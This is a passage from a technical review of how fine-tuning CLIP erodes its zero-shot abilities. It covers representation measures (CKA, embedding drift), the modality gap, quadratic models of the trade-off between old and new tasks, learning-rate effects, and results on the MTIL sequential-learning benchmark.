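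CKA, by contrast, cannot detect a rotation of the image vectors, because a rotation leaves every inner product between them unchanged. It would be exactly 1 in the cat and fox example, even though the zero-shot answer is wrong. The measured value of 0.40 therefore shows that fine-tuning did more than rotate the features. It does not show that information was lost, because stretching the features along some directions also lowers CKA, and a new linear probe can compensate for the stretching. The table shows how each measure responds to three idealised changes in the image vectors while the text vectors stay fixed.

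| Change in the image vectors | Zero-shot accuracy | CKA | Fit of the old dictionary | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rotate together | can fall | stays at 1 | worsens | unaffected |
| Some directions stretch | can fall | falls | worsens | can compensate |
| Two classes merge | falls | usually falls | usually worsens | falls |

The dictionary and CKA can also give different results on real models. When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the image vectors, CKA stayed at 1.00 to two decimals and unexplained variance at 0.23, but feature overlap was only 0.67. They then used the autoencoder as a constraint during training, in a method called SAE-FT.

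A model's features can drift far on these measures without a large loss of accuracy. For the same architecture and fine-tuning task, Morelli and colleagues report that zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, so the model kept 93% of its original accuracy. These accuracies come from another group's fine-tuned model, so the comparison with a CKA of 0.40 is only approximate. CKA may have fallen further than accuracy partly because Morelli and colleagues measured it on ImageNet pictures, the kind the model had just trained on, where its features were likely to change most.

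### Which measurements predict the loss

Someone who fine-tunes CLIP on satellite images may have no labelled test set for everything else the model should still do. Xia tested whether unlabelled images from the new task are enough to predict the loss. The study compared four quantities, all relative to the original model:

- CKA, averaged over the 12 blocks (groups of layers) of the image encoder.
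- Embedding drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between an image's old and new output vectors.
- Relative weight change, ‖θ − θ0‖ / ‖θ0‖, for the weights θ of the image encoder and their original values θ0.
- The change in attention entropy. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches, and in each block a summary vector called the CLS token collects information from them with weights a₁, …, a₄₉ that add up to 1. The entropy −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ is high when the weights are spread over many patches and zero when one patch has all the weight.

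Xia trained ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT and on Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 cat and dog breeds), using about 1,500 images for each. Xia used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a product of two thin matrices. Each method was run with four learning rates from 3·10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs of six epochs (passes through the training data). The main outcome was retention on CIFAR-100. After settling on the analysis, Xia repeated the grid on DTD (47 textures) and GTSRB (43 German traffic signs) to check the conclusions.

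Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Over the first 48 runs, CKA correlated with retention at ρ = 0.96. Embedding drift and weight change correlated with it at −0.92 and −0.84, negative because models that changed more tended to have lower retention. On the two further datasets, the correlations were 0.95 for CKA, −0.94 for embedding drift and −0.88 for weight change.

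CKA after the first of the six epochs predicted final retention just as well (ρ = 0.959), and the order of the runs hardly changed after that. Xia's learning rate peaked early, and the median run completed 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. The first epoch might be less informative if the learning rate rose more slowly.

The table gives averages over three seeds for the learning rates that did best on validation images from the new task.

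| Training data | Method | Change in attention entropy | CKA | Retention on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | +0.99% | 0.80 | 41.2% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | +0.98% | 0.90 | 86.4% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | −1.90% | 0.68 | 21.8% |
| Pets | LoRA | −0.35% | 0.94 | 97.7% |
| DTD | Full fine-tuning | +1.87% | 0.74 | 21.4% |
| DTD | LoRA | +0.86% | 0.95 | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | Full fine-tuning | −5.96% | 0.71 | 7.0% |
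| GTSRB | LoRA | −2.52% | 0.88 | 67.2% |

Even within one study, a higher CKA does not always mean that a model kept more of its accuracy. The model fine-tuned on Pets had a lower CKA than the one fine-tuned on GTSRB but kept three times as much of its accuracy. Values from different studies are even harder to compare. Morelli and colleagues found a CKA of 0.40 for one type of model that kept 93% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Xia's EuroSAT model had a CKA of 0.80 and kept 41%. The two studies used different training data, and Morelli and colleagues measured CKA only on the final image vectors, whereas Xia averaged it over all blocks.

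Xia hypothesized that aggressive fine-tuning narrows attention and that this narrowing tracks forgetting. The data only partly supported this. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning and LoRA changed attention entropy by almost the same amount, yet one model kept less than half as much accuracy as the other. Over all 48 runs, the correlation between the change in entropy and retention was only 0.36, because the direction of the change depended on the task and the learning rate. For example, full fine-tuning on EuroSAT broadened attention by 1.5% at the lowest learning rate and narrowed it by 2.3% at the highest.

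In every run, the last six blocks determined whether attention broadened or narrowed. Xia suggests that attention broadens when the evidence is spread across the picture, as with land use, and narrows when the class depends on a single object, as with pets. This predicted broadening for textures (DTD) and narrowing for traffic signs (GTSRB). In the last six blocks, attention broadened in seven of the eight DTD configurations and none of the eight GTSRB configurations.

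The high correlation for CKA is partly due to the wide range of settings. Retention after full fine-tuning on EuroSAT fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest, so any measure that grows with the learning rate will rank those runs fairly well. Choosing between similarly accurate models is harder. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, a random choice would retain 41.2% on average. The run with the highest CKA retained 50.1%, and the run with the least embedding drift retained 56.9%.

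The study also covers only one family of models and short training runs. Its 48 main runs contain only 16 distinct configurations, too few to establish that CKA is better than embedding drift or weight change. Because the design is correlational, it can't show that changes in the features cause the loss of accuracy, since larger weight updates could cause both. CKA and the zero-shot score are also closely related by construction, because both depend on the encoder's features. Xia addressed this by computing CKA from only the first four blocks, which still gave a correlation of 0.92.

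The size of a weight change is an imperfect guide to the damage, which matters for methods that limit the distance between the new and the original weights. Training only the last block at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning at 3·10⁻⁵ did, yet it retained 83.8% of the accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. This is probably because a change in an early block alters the input to every later one, while a change in the last block affects only the final step. On DTD, among the runs with nearly the best accuracy, the one with the smallest weight change had a retention of 23.0%, while another had 86.2%.

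### The modality gap

The measures Xia compared describe only the image encoder, but zero-shot classification also depends on where the text vectors lie. In CLIP, image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate narrow cones, a separation called the modality gap. Even an image and its correct class name have a low cosine similarity. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that similarities in the original model range from about 0 to 0.3. Classification still works because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an image scores 0.28 for "cat" and 0.22 for "fox", lowering both by 0.1 leaves "cat" as the prediction.

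Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on groups of ImageNet-R classes in sequence and tracked the average similarity between all images and all class names. This average fell steadily, so the gap between images and class names widened, and accuracy fell too. They attribute the widening to the cross-entropy loss, which pulls an image towards one class name and pushes it away from all the others. Within a single task, similarity to the correct name rose at first, then levelled off as similarity to the wrong names began to fall. *GR4CIL* (2026) reports the same overall decline and explains it the same way. This explanation is incomplete, however. The loss falls when the difference between right and wrong scores grows, but adding the same number to every class score, which shifts only their average, leaves it unchanged.

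Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pulled images and their class names together. This narrowed the gap between them, but the model still forgot. They concluded that training should keep the gap near its original size. On the first task, they record the epoch at which the average similarity between images and wrong class names has moved too far from its original value. They use this to choose how many epochs to train on each task.

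Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, followed the gap through MTIL, a benchmark that trains CLIP on eleven image datasets in sequence. They define the gap of a dataset as

GAP = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ cos(image i, its own text).

This definition uses only matching pairs, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged over all pairs, so one gap can narrow while the other widens. Each dataset's gap changed sharply when the model trained on that dataset, as expected. Under plain sequential fine-tuning, it also swung widely while the model trained on other datasets. To measure this unintended drift, Peng and colleagues removed the jump at the dataset's own training step and took the standard deviation of the rest.

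Methods with more drift in the gap tended to lose more accuracy. Two earlier methods that did well on MTIL's measure of zero-shot transfer still had drifting gaps, and both became worse at matching images with captions on Flickr30K. Peng and colleagues' method, which combines null-space projection with distillation from the original model, had the least drift on all four datasets they plot. This is an association across a handful of methods, and a method that keeps the whole encoder close to the original will have both a stable gap and good retention, whether or not the gap itself matters.

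Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, changed the gap without fine-tuning. They computed the gap vector g for the original ViT-B/32 by subtracting the average text vector from the average image vector. They then replaced each image vector x with x − αg and each class vector t_c with t_c + αg, which makes the two averages coincide at α = 0.5. Over ten datasets, the average gap shrank steadily as α rose from 0, while accuracy first rose and then fell.

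Their algebra explains why. Ignoring the final rescaling to length 1, the new score of class c is

⟨x − αg, t_c + αg⟩ = ⟨x, t_c⟩ + α⟨x, g⟩ − α⟨g, t_c⟩ − α²‖g‖².

The second and fourth terms are the same for every class, so they cannot change the answer. The third differs between classes, so the correction gives some classes a larger bonus than others. A correctly classified image becomes misclassified when a wrong class's bonus exceeds the right class's by more than the original margin between their scores. With the original scores of 0.28 for "cat" and 0.22 for "fox", a bonus of 0.01 for "cat" and 0.08 for "fox" would change the answer to "fox".

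At α = 0.5, classes with larger bonuses tended to gain more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 over the ten datasets. At the correction strength with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 images changed from correctly to incorrectly classified, and only 5,238 changed the other way. On average, five classes in each dataset received 67% of the new errors. Subtracting the bonus from the scores made the predictions less concentrated in every dataset and recovered part of the lost accuracy in most of them.

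This mechanism applies to a fixed shift of all the vectors, whereas fine-tuning changes each vector differently. Sato and colleagues also tested CLIPRefine, which trains CLIP further to reduce the gap. It shrank the gap and, on average, kept or improved accuracy. Classification can therefore improve or worsen as the average gap shrinks, depending on how the margins between classes change.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models trained from scratch. As the encoders grew, the gap mostly shrank, but zero-shot performance did not follow the same steady trend. Zero-shot performance could also worsen while the gap stayed constant. For example, if the image vectors rotated around the line through the centres of the two cones, the average similarity between images and texts would stay the same, but individual images could end up closest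 to the wrong class names.

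## The trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities

Learning a new task requires changing a model's weights, and any change can affect what the model could already do. The standard way to estimate the damage is to approximate the loss on old tasks as a quadratic function near the original weights. The estimate depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the loss is to movement in that direction.

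### The quadratic model

Let L be the loss on the old data, such as CLIP's contrastive loss on its original images and captions, and let Δ = θ − θ0 be the change in the weights. For a small change, a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ0) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient of L at θ0, which lists how steeply the loss rises along each weight. H is a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. It describes the curvature, meaning how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. If pre-training has reached the bottom of a valley, g is close to zero, and the old loss rises by about

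½(θ − θ0)ᵀH(θ − θ0).

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrite this as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the curvature in the direction of Δ. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5. The second can change by 1, ten times as far, for the same increase in loss. This may partly explain Xia's finding that training only the last block moved the weights further than full fine-tuning but did much less damage.

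The formula assumes that the gradient at θ0 is close to zero and that the step is small enough for a quadratic to describe the loss. Watts and colleagues justify the first assumption by the length of pre-training. They also warn that low curvature at θ0 guarantees nothing about steps that leave the region where the quadratic is accurate.

For CLIP, the assumption that the gradient g is zero is doubtful even if pre-training was long enough. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 depends on the loss on CIFAR-100, and a minimum of the contrastive loss on internet captions need not be a minimum of that loss. If g is not zero, the term gᵀΔ can be negative, so a small step can improve an old ability. For example, if the old loss changes by −0.2t + ½t² after a move of length t, it falls until t = 0.2, then rises, passing its starting value at t = 0.4.

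### What a penalty costs

The simplest version of the trade-off has one weight. It starts at 0, the best value for the old task, while the best value for the new task is 1. Both losses have curvature 1, so the old loss is ½θ² and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)². If a penalty of strength λ discourages leaving the original value, training minimises

½(θ − 1)² + ½λθ².

The derivative, (θ − 1) + λθ, is zero at θ = 1/(1 + λ). The table shows the loss on each of the two tasks for each choice of λ.

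| λ | θ | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| very large | near 0 | near 0.5 | near 0 |

A weak penalty gives a good trade-off here. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 adds only 0.02 to the new loss and takes 0.18 off the old one, because the new loss is almost flat near its minimum. The old loss is also almost flat near its minimum, so a very strong penalty does more harm than good. Raising λ beyond 4 can remove at most another 0.02 from the old loss, but it adds up to 0.18 to the new one.

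If the old task has curvature h instead of 1, every number in the last column is multiplied by h, and the sum of the two losses is lowest at λ = h. A real model has many weights with different curvatures, so a single λ is too strong for some and too weak for others. One response is Fisher weighting, which scales the penalty on each weight by an estimate of that weight's importance.

Xia's results on EuroSAT show the same uneven pricing. In the table, each method has the learning rate shown, and retention is on CIFAR-100.

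| Method | EuroSAT accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.1% | 100% |
| Last block only, 10⁻⁵ | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10⁻⁵ | 97.2% | 41.2% |

Fine-tuning the last block instead of training a linear probe raises accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers retention by 2.9. Full fine-tuning raises accuracy by 2 points over LoRA but lowers retention by 45. These are four different methods, though, so the table doesn't show how much retention any one of them would lose if it were trained to a higher accuracy.

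### Pareto stationarity and opposed gradients

At θ = 0.5 in the one-weight example, increasing θ slightly lowers the new loss and raises the old one, and decreasing it does the opposite. A point is Pareto-stationary if no small step lowers both losses to first order, that is, judging by their slopes alone.

Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, prove that training on a weighted sum of two losses always ends at such a point if it converges. Let C be the loss on the new task and R a penalty for moving away from the original model. Where C + λR is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, so

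∇C = −λ∇R.

The two gradients point in opposite directions, so any step that lowers C raises R. Changing λ only selects a different compromise between the two.

Marouf and colleagues also measured the angle between the two gradients in prompt learning, which trains only the prompt vectors. They started with prompts from CoOp and from KgCoOp, a similar method with a penalty that keeps the class vectors near CLIP's own. They continued training these prompts with a cross-entropy loss on half of each dataset's classes and a penalty on the angle between the new and original text vectors. They then computed both gradients over the full training set. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

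| Dataset | From CoOp | From KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| Food-101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

All eight values are negative, but this is weaker evidence of a conflict than it looks, because the cosine is always −1 at an exact minimum of C + λR where neither gradient is zero. Marouf and colleagues point this out, and attribute the values above −1 to incomplete convergence and a third term in the training loss. R is also only a stand-in for the ability that matters, since moving the text vectors away from their original positions does not necessarily lower accuracy on the other half of the classes.

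They compared seven changes to the training procedure on Caltech101 and Flowers102. The best raised the harmonic mean of the accuracies on trained and unseen classes by 0.40 points, while retuning λ alone gained up to 0.26. One variant trained the prompt to reproduce the original model's predictions. On Flowers102, it raised accuracy on unseen classes from 75.5% to 76.2% but lowered it on trained classes from 94.2% to 87.5%. This trade-off limits a single prompt, and Marouf and colleagues did better by training two and blending their text vectors.

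### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Changing the learning rate also moves a model along the trade-off, even without a penalty. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2021 that raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ for CLIP ViT-B/16 increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8. The last tenfold increase barely changed ImageNet accuracy but had a large effect on accuracy under shift. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come at the lower rates and most of the loss at the higher ones, much as in the one-weight example.

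Xia's more recent runs mostly show the same pattern. Retention fell with every increase in the learning rate for full fine-tuning on EuroSAT and Pets, and for LoRA on EuroSAT. The exception was LoRA on Pets, where the model kept between 97.7% and 100.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at every rate.

A low learning rate can also preserve old abilities simply because the model learns very little. In an earlier set of 80 runs reported in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026), ViT-B/32 trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ kept nearly all of its zero-shot accuracy but classified only 19.1% of the Pets validation images correctly.

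At 5·10⁻⁵, the same method reached 91.9% on Pets and still scored 51.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.2% for the original model. The best full fine-tuning setting reached 91.2% on Pets but only 5.0% on CIFAR-100. Since the two models were almost equally accurate on Pets, learning that task did not require most of the drop in CIFAR-100 accuracy seen with full fine-tuning.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

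One argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is that a model has a fixed number of weights. If pre-training has used them all to fit the old data, any improvement on the new data must worsen the fit to the old. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* considers this explanation for a puzzling result in language models, where longer pre-training can lead to more forgetting during fine-tuning. The better a model fits its original data, the more of that fit it would have to give up. Two tasks can also conflict directly. For example, no single text vector for "boxer" is ideal for both the dog and the athlete.

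The opposing argument is that the fine-tuning data rarely determine a single best setting of the weights. CLIP ViT-B/32 has 151 million weights across its two encoders, and Xia fine-tuned it on 1,600 EuroSAT images. Many settings of the weights fit so few images about equally well, and some may damage the model's old abilities far less than the one training reaches.

A model with two weights can get worse at an old task even when the new task doesn't conflict with it. Let the old loss be ½θ₁² and the new loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², with both weights starting at 0. Both losses are zero at (0, 1). But the new loss has the same slope along both weights, so gradient descent changes them equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the old loss is 0.125. A penalty on the distance from the starting point doesn't lead it to (0, 1) either, because (0.5, 0.5) is the closest point to the start where the new loss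 is zero.

One can test whether such choices matter in practice by comparing models that have reached the same loss on the new task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* does this for four language models of about a billion weights each, fine-tuned on conversations with an assistant. At any given training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had rotated further from the original ones. Capacity alone cannot explain the difference, because the models trained at higher and lower rates had the same capacity.

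The paper traces the difference to individual training steps. Over the first 100 updates, larger steps rotated the features roughly in proportion to step size but reduced the loss less than proportionally. Suppose a step of size 1 rotates the features by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 1, while a step of size 2 rotates them by 2 units and lowers the loss by 1.5. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, with 3 units of rotation in total, or two large steps, with 4.

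How much a model forgets also depends on the model that fine-tuning starts from. Watts and colleagues pre-trained small language models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat regions of the loss. Each SAM update computes the gradient a short step uphill from the current weights, then applies it to the current weights. They fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter SAM model and a conventionally trained model of the same size on computer code. At the same loss on the code, the pre-training loss had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and by 0.5 for the other, an 80% reduction in forgetting.

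SAM kept this advantage when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pre-training loss, so slower training does not explain it. Higher learning rates during pre-training also reduced later forgetting, even when they made the original model slightly worse. In a larger test, they applied SAM only late in the training of a model with a billion weights, and forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics fell by 31%. Someone who downloads CLIP cannot repeat its pre-training, but these results show that how much the same two tasks conflict can depend on the curvature around θ0.

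None of this removes the trade-off. All four language models in the learning-rate experiment lost some general ability at every rate, and the SAM models still forgot. The evidence at equal loss comes from language models. The closest comparison for CLIP is Xia's pair of models, which had similar accuracy on Pets but differed in method as well as learning rate.

### Abilities that rise before they fall

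*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) reports that performance on other tasks often does not decline throughout fine-tuning, as it would if learning the new task conflicted with keeping old abilities from the first step. The researchers fine-tuned six models, two from OpenAI's CLIP family and four similar ones, and tested them at several points during training. Their main test matches pictures to descriptions of a class that leave out its name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of attributes.

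In one set of runs, a large model was trained on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, and tested on 348 other classes from a second bird dataset. When the training text contained only class names, accuracy on the other classes rose from 13.9% to 15.6% by epoch 12, then fell to 13.7% by epoch 40, when accuracy at recognising the training species by name was highest. Another version also trained on attributes, which it processed separately from the class names, and randomly left the names out. Its accuracy on the other classes rose to 17.7% at epoch 20, then fell to 14.5% by epoch 60, when its accuracy on the training species was highest.

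Onda and colleagues also trained all six models on ImageNet with four kinds of text and tested them on three bird and butterfly datasets, giving 72 combinations. In 65 of these, accuracy on the bird or butterfly dataset peaked before the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy, and in 54 of those 65 it had fallen by more than half a point by that checkpoint. On ImageNet, only 11 of the 24 runs peaked early.

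An early peak does not always mean the model improved, because the highest score after training began may still be below the original one. Accuracy rose above its original level at some point in 50 of the 72 combinations, and by more than half a point in 30. With class names alone, the setting closest to ordinary fine-tuning, it rose by more than half a point in only 5 of 18 combinations. Each combination was run only once, and picking the best of several noisy scores produces small apparent gains by chance. The attribute test also differs from ordinary zero-shot classification, and the bird datasets are closely related to each other.

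Still, the larger rises are hard to explain if the conflict begins at the first step. They fit the Taylor expansion with a nonzero gradient, where a short move can help an old ability and a longer one in the same direction harms it. Measurements of the weights also support this explanation. Onda and colleagues found no consistent relation between how far the weights had moved by the peak and how much the attribute score had improved. After the peak, models whose weights moved further tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.50 for attribute descriptions and 0.73 for class names.

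## How losses build up over a sequence of tasks

Someone who has fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images may later want the same model to recognise aircraft, and after that car models. Sequential fine-tuning trains the model on each task in turn without going back to earlier data. Each round can damage both the zero-shot ability from pre-training and the skills gained in earlier rounds.

### The MTIL benchmark

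The most widely used test of both kinds of damage is MTIL (Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning), which Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*. It consists of eleven datasets with 1,201 classes in total, including handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (Caltech101) and scenes (SUN397). The model trains on them in one of two orders:

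- Order I (alphabetical): Aircraft, Caltech101, CIFAR-100, DTD, EuroSAT, Flowers, Food, MNIST, Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, SUN397.
- Order II (random): Stanford Cars, Food, MNIST, Oxford Pets, Flowers, SUN397, Aircraft, Caltech101, DTD, EuroSAT, CIFAR-100.

After each task, the researchers test the model on all eleven datasets. They specify which dataset each image comes from, so the model chooses only among that dataset's classes. The results form a table with one row per training stage and one column per dataset. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

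| After training on | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 90 |

MTIL summarises such a table in three scores:

- Transfer covers tasks that the model has not yet trained on, which are the entries above the diagonal. It averages each column first, giving 60 for B and 45 for C, and then averages the columns, giving 52.5.
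- Avg. is the mean of all entries, here 72.2.
- Last is the mean of the bottom row, here 80.

Transfer leaves out the first dataset in the order, because the model is never tested on it before training on it. The original CLIP model therefore scores 69.4% on Transfer in order I, where the difficult Aircraft dataset comes first, and 65.4% in order II, where Cars comes first. MTIL also does not measure zero-shot ability at the end of the sequence, because by then the model has trained on every dataset.

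### Sequential fine-tuning without constraints

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on each task for 1,000 batches of 64 images. Transfer fell from 69.4% to 44.6% in order I and from 65.4% to 46.6% in order II. Avg. fell from 65.3% to 55.9% in order I and 56.2% in order II, so over the whole sequence the models did worse than the original would have done without fine-tuning.

The Last score rose from 65.3% to 77.3% in order I, but only to 67.4% in order II. Eleven copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on one dataset, averaged 89.2%.

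The next table shows accuracy on the six datasets with the largest drops before the model trained on them, and on Aircraft. "Before" is the average accuracy over the stages before the model trained on that dataset, and "end" is the accuracy after all eleven tasks.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned alone | Before, order I | End, order I | Before, order II | End, order II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
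| Stanford Cars | 64.7 | 89.6 | 20.5 | 77.3 | – | 24.0 |
| Flowers | 71.0 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 71.1 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.0 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 92.9 | 57.9 | 87.4 |
| Food | 88.5 | 92.7 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 37.7 | 88.1 |
| EuroSAT | 54.9 | 98.9 | 35.6 | 88.9 | 26.6 | 81.0 |
| Aircraft | 24.3 | 62.0 | – | 31.0 | 11.1 | 29.5 |

Zero-shot accuracy on Cars, Aircraft and Flowers fell by more than half in at least one task order. In all three, the model must separate many similar classes, such as 196 kinds of car, which probably leaves only small margins between the class scores.

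In order II, the model trained on Cars first, and its accuracy on that dataset fell from 64.7% before fine-tuning to 24.0% at the end of the sequence. Accuracy on Food and Flowers also ended well below where it started. On all three datasets, later tasks lowered accuracy by more than training on the dataset had raised it.

### Forgetting pre-training and forgetting earlier tasks

Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, has mostly dealt with how the model forgets earlier tasks. The usual remedies need something from those tasks, such as stored images or an estimate of how important each weight was. Ding and colleagues point out that neither is practical for CLIP's pre-training, which had no classes from which to store examples and would take too much computation to repeat just to estimate the weights' importance.

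Zheng and colleagues tested three older methods on MTIL:

- LwF (Learning without Forgetting) uses distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs. Here the model learns to match the predictions of its own previous version on images from the current task.
- LwF-VR, by Ding and colleagues, does the same but compares the predictions over random strings of words from CLIP's vocabulary instead of real class names.
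- iCaRL keeps a small store of representative images from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training, which is known as replay.

| Method | Transfer, order I | Last, order I | Transfer, order II | Last, order II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 | 46.6 | 67.4 |
| LwF | 56.9 | 74.6 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| LwF-VR | 57.2 | 76.6 | 53.1 | 68.3 |
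| iCaRL | 50.4 | 80.1 | 50.9 | 71.6 |

Replay should protect earlier tasks better than it protects what the model learned in pre-training. Training on stored photographs of aircraft directly penalises a model that stops recognising aircraft. It does little to preserve recognition of flowers or food, which the model has not yet been fine-tuned on, and nobody outside OpenAI can replay CLIP's own training data.

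The results fit this expectation only in part. In order I, iCaRL had the best Last score of the three methods and the worst Transfer score, but in order II LwF was slightly ahead of it on both. iCaRL scored higher than plain fine-tuning in both orders, by 5.8 and 4.3 points on Transfer and by 2.8 and 4.2 points on Last, although Zheng and colleagues write that replay sacrifices zero-shot performance. Compared with plain fine-tuning, replay therefore helped earlier tasks no more than untrained ones, but it protected the untrained ones less well than LwF did.

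Results on individual datasets suggest that replay protects zero-shot ability better once the stored examples are more varied. In order I, iCaRL's Transfer accuracy was within four points of plain fine-tuning's on CIFAR-100, DTD and EuroSAT, which come third to fifth, but 11 to 17 points higher on Pets, Cars and SUN397, which come last. Replay cannot be the only difference between the two methods, because iCaRL was 10.5 points worse on Caltech101, which comes second, when there were no earlier tasks to replay.

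Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of forgetting separately in *TASSO*, using ViT-B/16 on eight datasets and taking the worst drop in accuracy instead of the average. For a dataset the model has not yet trained on, this is the original accuracy minus the lowest accuracy before the model trains on it. For a dataset the model has trained on, it is the accuracy just after that training minus the lowest accuracy at any later stage. The table gives the drops in percentage points, averaged over eight task orders.

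| Method | Zero-shot loss | Forgetting of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| LwF | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| iCaRL | 12.9 | 8.0 |

The two methods have the same strengths as in order I of MTIL, but they differ little in how much forgetting they removed. LwF removed about half of the zero-shot loss and iCaRL about two fifths, while each removed roughly a third of the forgetting.

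"Plain fine-tuning" can also refer to different training settings. On one of their eight task orders, Sun and colleagues report that zero-shot performance dropped by 24.8 points for the baseline. When they ran their own method without its constraints, using only the cross-entropy loss and a frozen text encoder, the drop was 11.6 points. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.9%. Some of the drop that researchers attribute to sequential training may therefore come from the training settings.

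### How drift compounds

In sequential fine-tuning, each task starts from weights that earlier tasks have already moved. The quadratic approximation of the old loss shows why this matters. If two tasks move the weights by Δ₁ and then Δ₂, the old loss rises by

½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂.

The first two terms are the damage each move would do on its own, and the last term depends on how the moves combine. Suppose the old loss is ½θ², with θ starting at 0, and each task raises θ by 1. The first move raises the loss by 0.5, but the second raises it by 1.5 because the loss is steeper away from its minimum. If the second task instead moved a different weight by the same amount, with the same curvature and no interaction with θ, it would add only 0.5. If it moved θ back to 0, the loss would return to 0. Over n equal moves, the loss grows with n² if they all point the same way and with n if they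 do not interact.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that drift from earlier tasks can carry over into later ones. They used distillation on a varied set of images and compared two sources for the target outputs. Transfer was 56.8% and Last was 83.0% when the targets came from the original CLIP, compared with 53.9% and 80.7% when they came from the model from the previous task. In the second case, the model is trained on each new task to reproduce any drift from the one before.

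Longer sequences can do far more damage. Zheng and colleagues also divided CIFAR-100 into 10, 20 or 50 steps, with 10, 5 or 2 new classes per step. The figures are the final model's accuracy on all 100 classes at once.

| Method | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no training | 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.2 | 43.1 | 18.9 |
| LwF | 48.0 | 40.6 | 32.9 |
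| LwF-VR | 70.8 | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| iCaRL | 71.0 | 64.6 | 59.1 |

After 50 steps of plain fine-tuning, the model had trained on every class but scored 18.9%. The untouched model scored 65.9%, and all three older methods also ended below it. Drift is probably not the only cause, because each step contains images of just two classes and plain fine-tuning does nothing to counter a bias towards the most recent classes.

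The loss depends on more than the number of steps. On TinyImageNet, the model learned 100 classes first and then another 100 in 5, 10 or 20 steps. Plain fine-tuning ended at 46.7%, 41.5% and 44.6% accuracy respectively, compared with about 65% for the original model. On 100 ImageNet classes split into ten parts, it ended at 70.7%, only about four points below the original.

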